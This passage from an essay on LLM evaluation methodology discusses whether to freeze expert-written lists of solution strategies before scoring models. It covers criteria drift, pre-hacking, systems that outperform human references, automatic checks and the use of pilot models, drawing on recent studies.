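*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that people write before and after seeing outputs. The participants were ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers) and ten lay people who had previously used help with diet or maths. Each person worked on three requests, such as one for dietary advice about Crohn's disease. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then about 15 minutes adding and revising criteria while reading three models' answers. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went through the same two stages.

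The experts noticed real problems during the second stage. One dietitian read an answer that recommended potentially harmful diets and added a criterion that ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling. If that dietitian's list had been frozen after the first stage, it would not have excluded those diets by name.

But the later criteria also converged on features already in the answers. After one answer began by saying that a product was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added the criterion that an answer should say right away whether the product is an ideal choice. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. The models were worse, because they turned what was in the answers into requirements and didn't add criteria about what was missing. In one case, a model's criterion required answers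 to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian didn't want the term used at all.

These results support both sides. It makes sense to let experts look at outputs, given the harmful diets, but the convergence is a good reason not to score those same outputs with the resulting criteria, since answers will do well on criteria that people copied from them.

Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the drift is overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting the examples at hand so closely that the result doesn't generalise. They can't tell from their study. Everyone saw the request first and the answers second, and no group got a second attempt without seeing answers, so some of the new criteria may have come just from another 15 minutes of thought. They also didn't test which criteria lead to more reliable grades.

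They advise having experts write criteria from the request alone and then, if there's enough money, check the outputs for anything the criteria omit. This is close to a committed list with an addition log, although they don't suggest sealing the first version.

The case for open criteria is stronger in training than in comparisons between systems, which need the same standard for every system. A training rubric has to change as the model finds new ways to score well. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) found that criteria drawn from comparing responses broadened the original human-written rubrics, for instance by rewarding evidence and practicality.

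### Choosing a list to suit the result

An evaluator can also bias a list before any outputs exist. Maziarz makes this argument about preregistration in science. Researchers have an incentive to publish novel results, and results often depend on small, defensible choices about how to run a study. A researcher who must register a design in advance can still pick the one most likely to produce a publishable result, which Maziarz calls *pre-hacking*. For example, a drug trial's sponsor can enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. The trial can then follow its plan exactly and still make the drug look better than it would in ordinary use.

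A developer whose model is good with tools but bad with liquids could do the same by committing a list of five tools. All five might work, and the timestamp would be genuine.

Authors can also shape a list without meaning to. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same 15 interviews on each of six themes and asked them to write categories for sorting what people had said. One model's lists averaged 15 categories and another's averaged 25. Each model applied its own list fairly consistently (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.76 and 0.92), so consistent grading doesn't show that a list is neutral or complete. Each model wrote only one list per theme, so some of the variation could be chance.

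These are reasons to be careful about who writes the list, not to leave it open. A biased author can skew either kind of list, but can also adjust an open one after seeing the results. Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder, and mainly denies that it can fix a whole field in which many teams compete for novelty.

The best protection is to have several people with no stake in the result write their lists separately, and to publish each list with the combined one. Developers could also nominate strategies before the freeze without seeing anyone else's. If several matching rules are reasonable, the evaluator can commit all of them and report every result. Vaccaro suggests something similar for experiments, and also suggests recording how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. Vaccaro acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie about this, but argues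 that a public record makes lying riskier.

### Systems that outdo the experts

Another objection is that the committed score gives no credit for ideas that are better than the human ones on the list.

AI systems may already be above that ceiling on some tasks. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removed the conclusions from documents such as research papers and accident reports, then asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. It also extracted hypotheses from the original documents and entered them anonymously. In pairwise comparisons by a model judge, the set from the documents came fourth, behind those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Scoring the models by how well they matched the documents' hypotheses would have penalised the top three for departing from a set that the judge considered worse.

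This shows that matching a human reference can be a poor measure of quality. It doesn't show that the models outdid experts at their best, because AI agents extracted the reference hypotheses and the people who wrote the documents weren't trying to produce an impressive set.

Evaluators can avoid the problem without giving up the list. *AInstein* (2025) reports whether a solution to a research problem succeeds separately from whether it matches the original human solution. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compares an agent's method with human solutions and gives up to four points for a method unlike any of them.

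Rewarding departures from the list creates the opposite problem, because an output can then earn points for using a strategy that the list happened to omit. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a maths solution counted as creative because it used the lifting-the-exponent lemma, while the reference solutions factored a difference of squares. That lemma is a standard tool in competition maths, and if the references had included it, the same solution would probably have counted as ordinary.

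The augmented score avoids both problems only if the adjudicators can recognise a good idea that the experts didn't have. Recognising such ideas will get harder as systems improve, particularly on tasks where nobody can test them.

### When a computer can check the answer

On some tasks, nobody needs a list to accept a solution. If a proof passes a proof checker, it's correct whatever strategy it uses. The same goes for a program that does what the task requires, although the SWE-bench audits show that the tests for this can be unfair.

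But checking one solution gives no information about the others. Suppose a system adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. A calculator can confirm that its answer, 5,050, is right, but somebody has to know that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101 to say that the system missed a quicker way. One such solution is enough to show that the system missed something better, though working out what share of the alternatives it missed requires a full list of them.

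Automatic checks also make lists easier to produce. The evaluator can test every entry before the freeze, which keeps doubtful ones like the skewer off the list, and adjudicators only have to decide whether an off-list solution is distinct. But if the evaluation only measures whether systems get the right answer, a strategy list is a waste of effort.

### Drafting from pilot outputs, then freezing

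A compromise is to let evaluators learn from outputs they won't be scoring. They draft the list, run pilot models that aren't under test, add any valid strategies that turn up, freeze the list, and only then run the systems they want to compare.

Researchers who sort text into categories already work in a similar way. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) uses one set of labelled documents to find problems in a codebook and plan revisions, and a separate set only to evaluate the revisions. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), researchers ran two pilot rounds, with 5 and then 25 responses per question. When several model coders kept choosing "Other", the researchers added a category they took to be missing, and later froze the codebooks. An evaluator could do the same when pilot solutions match nothing on the list. But these researchers had drafted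 their codebooks after reading all the responses, so freezing them kept the coding consistent but didn't prevent hindsight from influencing the categories.

The pilot models' strengths and weaknesses can also distort what stays on the list. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates grading rubrics automatically, using five sample responses from a strong model and three from a weaker one. It drops any criterion that the weaker model passes more often than the stronger one by over 10 percentage points. On separate responses, the finished rubrics' rankings matched those of expert-written rubrics more closely than the best rival method's rankings did.

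That filter makes sense for a rubric that should reward better answers, but it would be a mistake for a strategy list. A strategy should stay on the list if it works, regardless of which models find it. Suppose the wire tongs appear in one of the strong model's five answers and one of the weaker model's three. The difference in rates is 0.20 − 0.33 = −0.13, so the filter would delete the tongs, and overlooking them would no longer count as a miss.

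Even without a filter, the choice of pilot model can decide the winner. Suppose the evaluator uses an older model from System B's developer, which suggests the compressed air and the sling. If both work, the frozen list grows to seven strategies, and B beats A by 4 to 3. If the pilot model instead comes from A's developer and suggests only water, adhesive and the vacuum hose, the list stays at five and A wins by 3 to 2.

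Evidence is mixed on how much such similarities matter in practice. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes test sets that researchers filtered to be hard for one model. Most models built on the same pretrained model as that one then fell several places in the rankings. Similarity was a disadvantage because the filtering targeted that model's weaknesses. A strategy list would instead include the pilot model's own ideas, which would help related models.

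On the other hand, *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety test, found no clear advantage for the five model families that had helped filter its questions. Only two of the five scored above the other models, and both already had a reputation for safety. This comparison is crude, since a family could gain from the filtering and still score below average.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by using pilot models from several developers and recording where each entry came from. They can then recompute the scores without entries that came only from a relative of a tested system. In the example with B's older relative, this would remove the air and the sling and put A back in front, so readers would know that B's lead depended on the pilot model.

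Experts should write their lists before they see any pilot outputs. Otherwise, given the convergence that Szymanski and colleagues found, they could all drift towards the pilot models' ideas. The evaluator should also decide before the pilot how its results can change the list. Vaccaro recommends staged registration, in which researchers commit to rules such as "if accuracy is below 20%, we will increase the context length" before they run the pilot. An equivalent rule here would be to add every pilot strategy that two blind adjudicators accept.

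### When freezing is worth the cost

Sealing a list takes minutes. Most of the work is in writing it, testing the entries, and ruling on what the AI systems produce. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that preregistration can also cause stress and lengthen projects, though researchers recommend it overall.

Freezing the list is easiest to justify when an evaluator wants to claim publicly that a system missed something, especially if they or their readers have a stake in the answer. A company that compares its own model with a rival's should freeze the list. A programmer who wants to know why a single system keeps failing has little reason to, and can let the criteria drift, as the participants in Shankar's study did.

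The experts also have to know the task well enough to write a decent list. If each new pilot model produces several valid strategies that nobody had thought of, it's too early to freeze the list. The evaluator should read outputs freely, label the results exploratory, and commit a list for a new set of tasks once such unexpected strategies become rare.

Freezing the list also requires adjudicators, or at least a reliable automatic check, for answers that aren't on it. An evaluator who has neither can still report which listed strategies each system produced, but shouldn't mark the other answers wrong.

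Even a good list eventually needs replacing. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, discourages using one 2021 search collection because the number of documents had grown so much that the pool of judged documents was biased. A strategy list is due for replacement when the addition log contains more valid strategies than the list, because by then the committed score mostly measures how closely a system resembles the experts who wrote the list.
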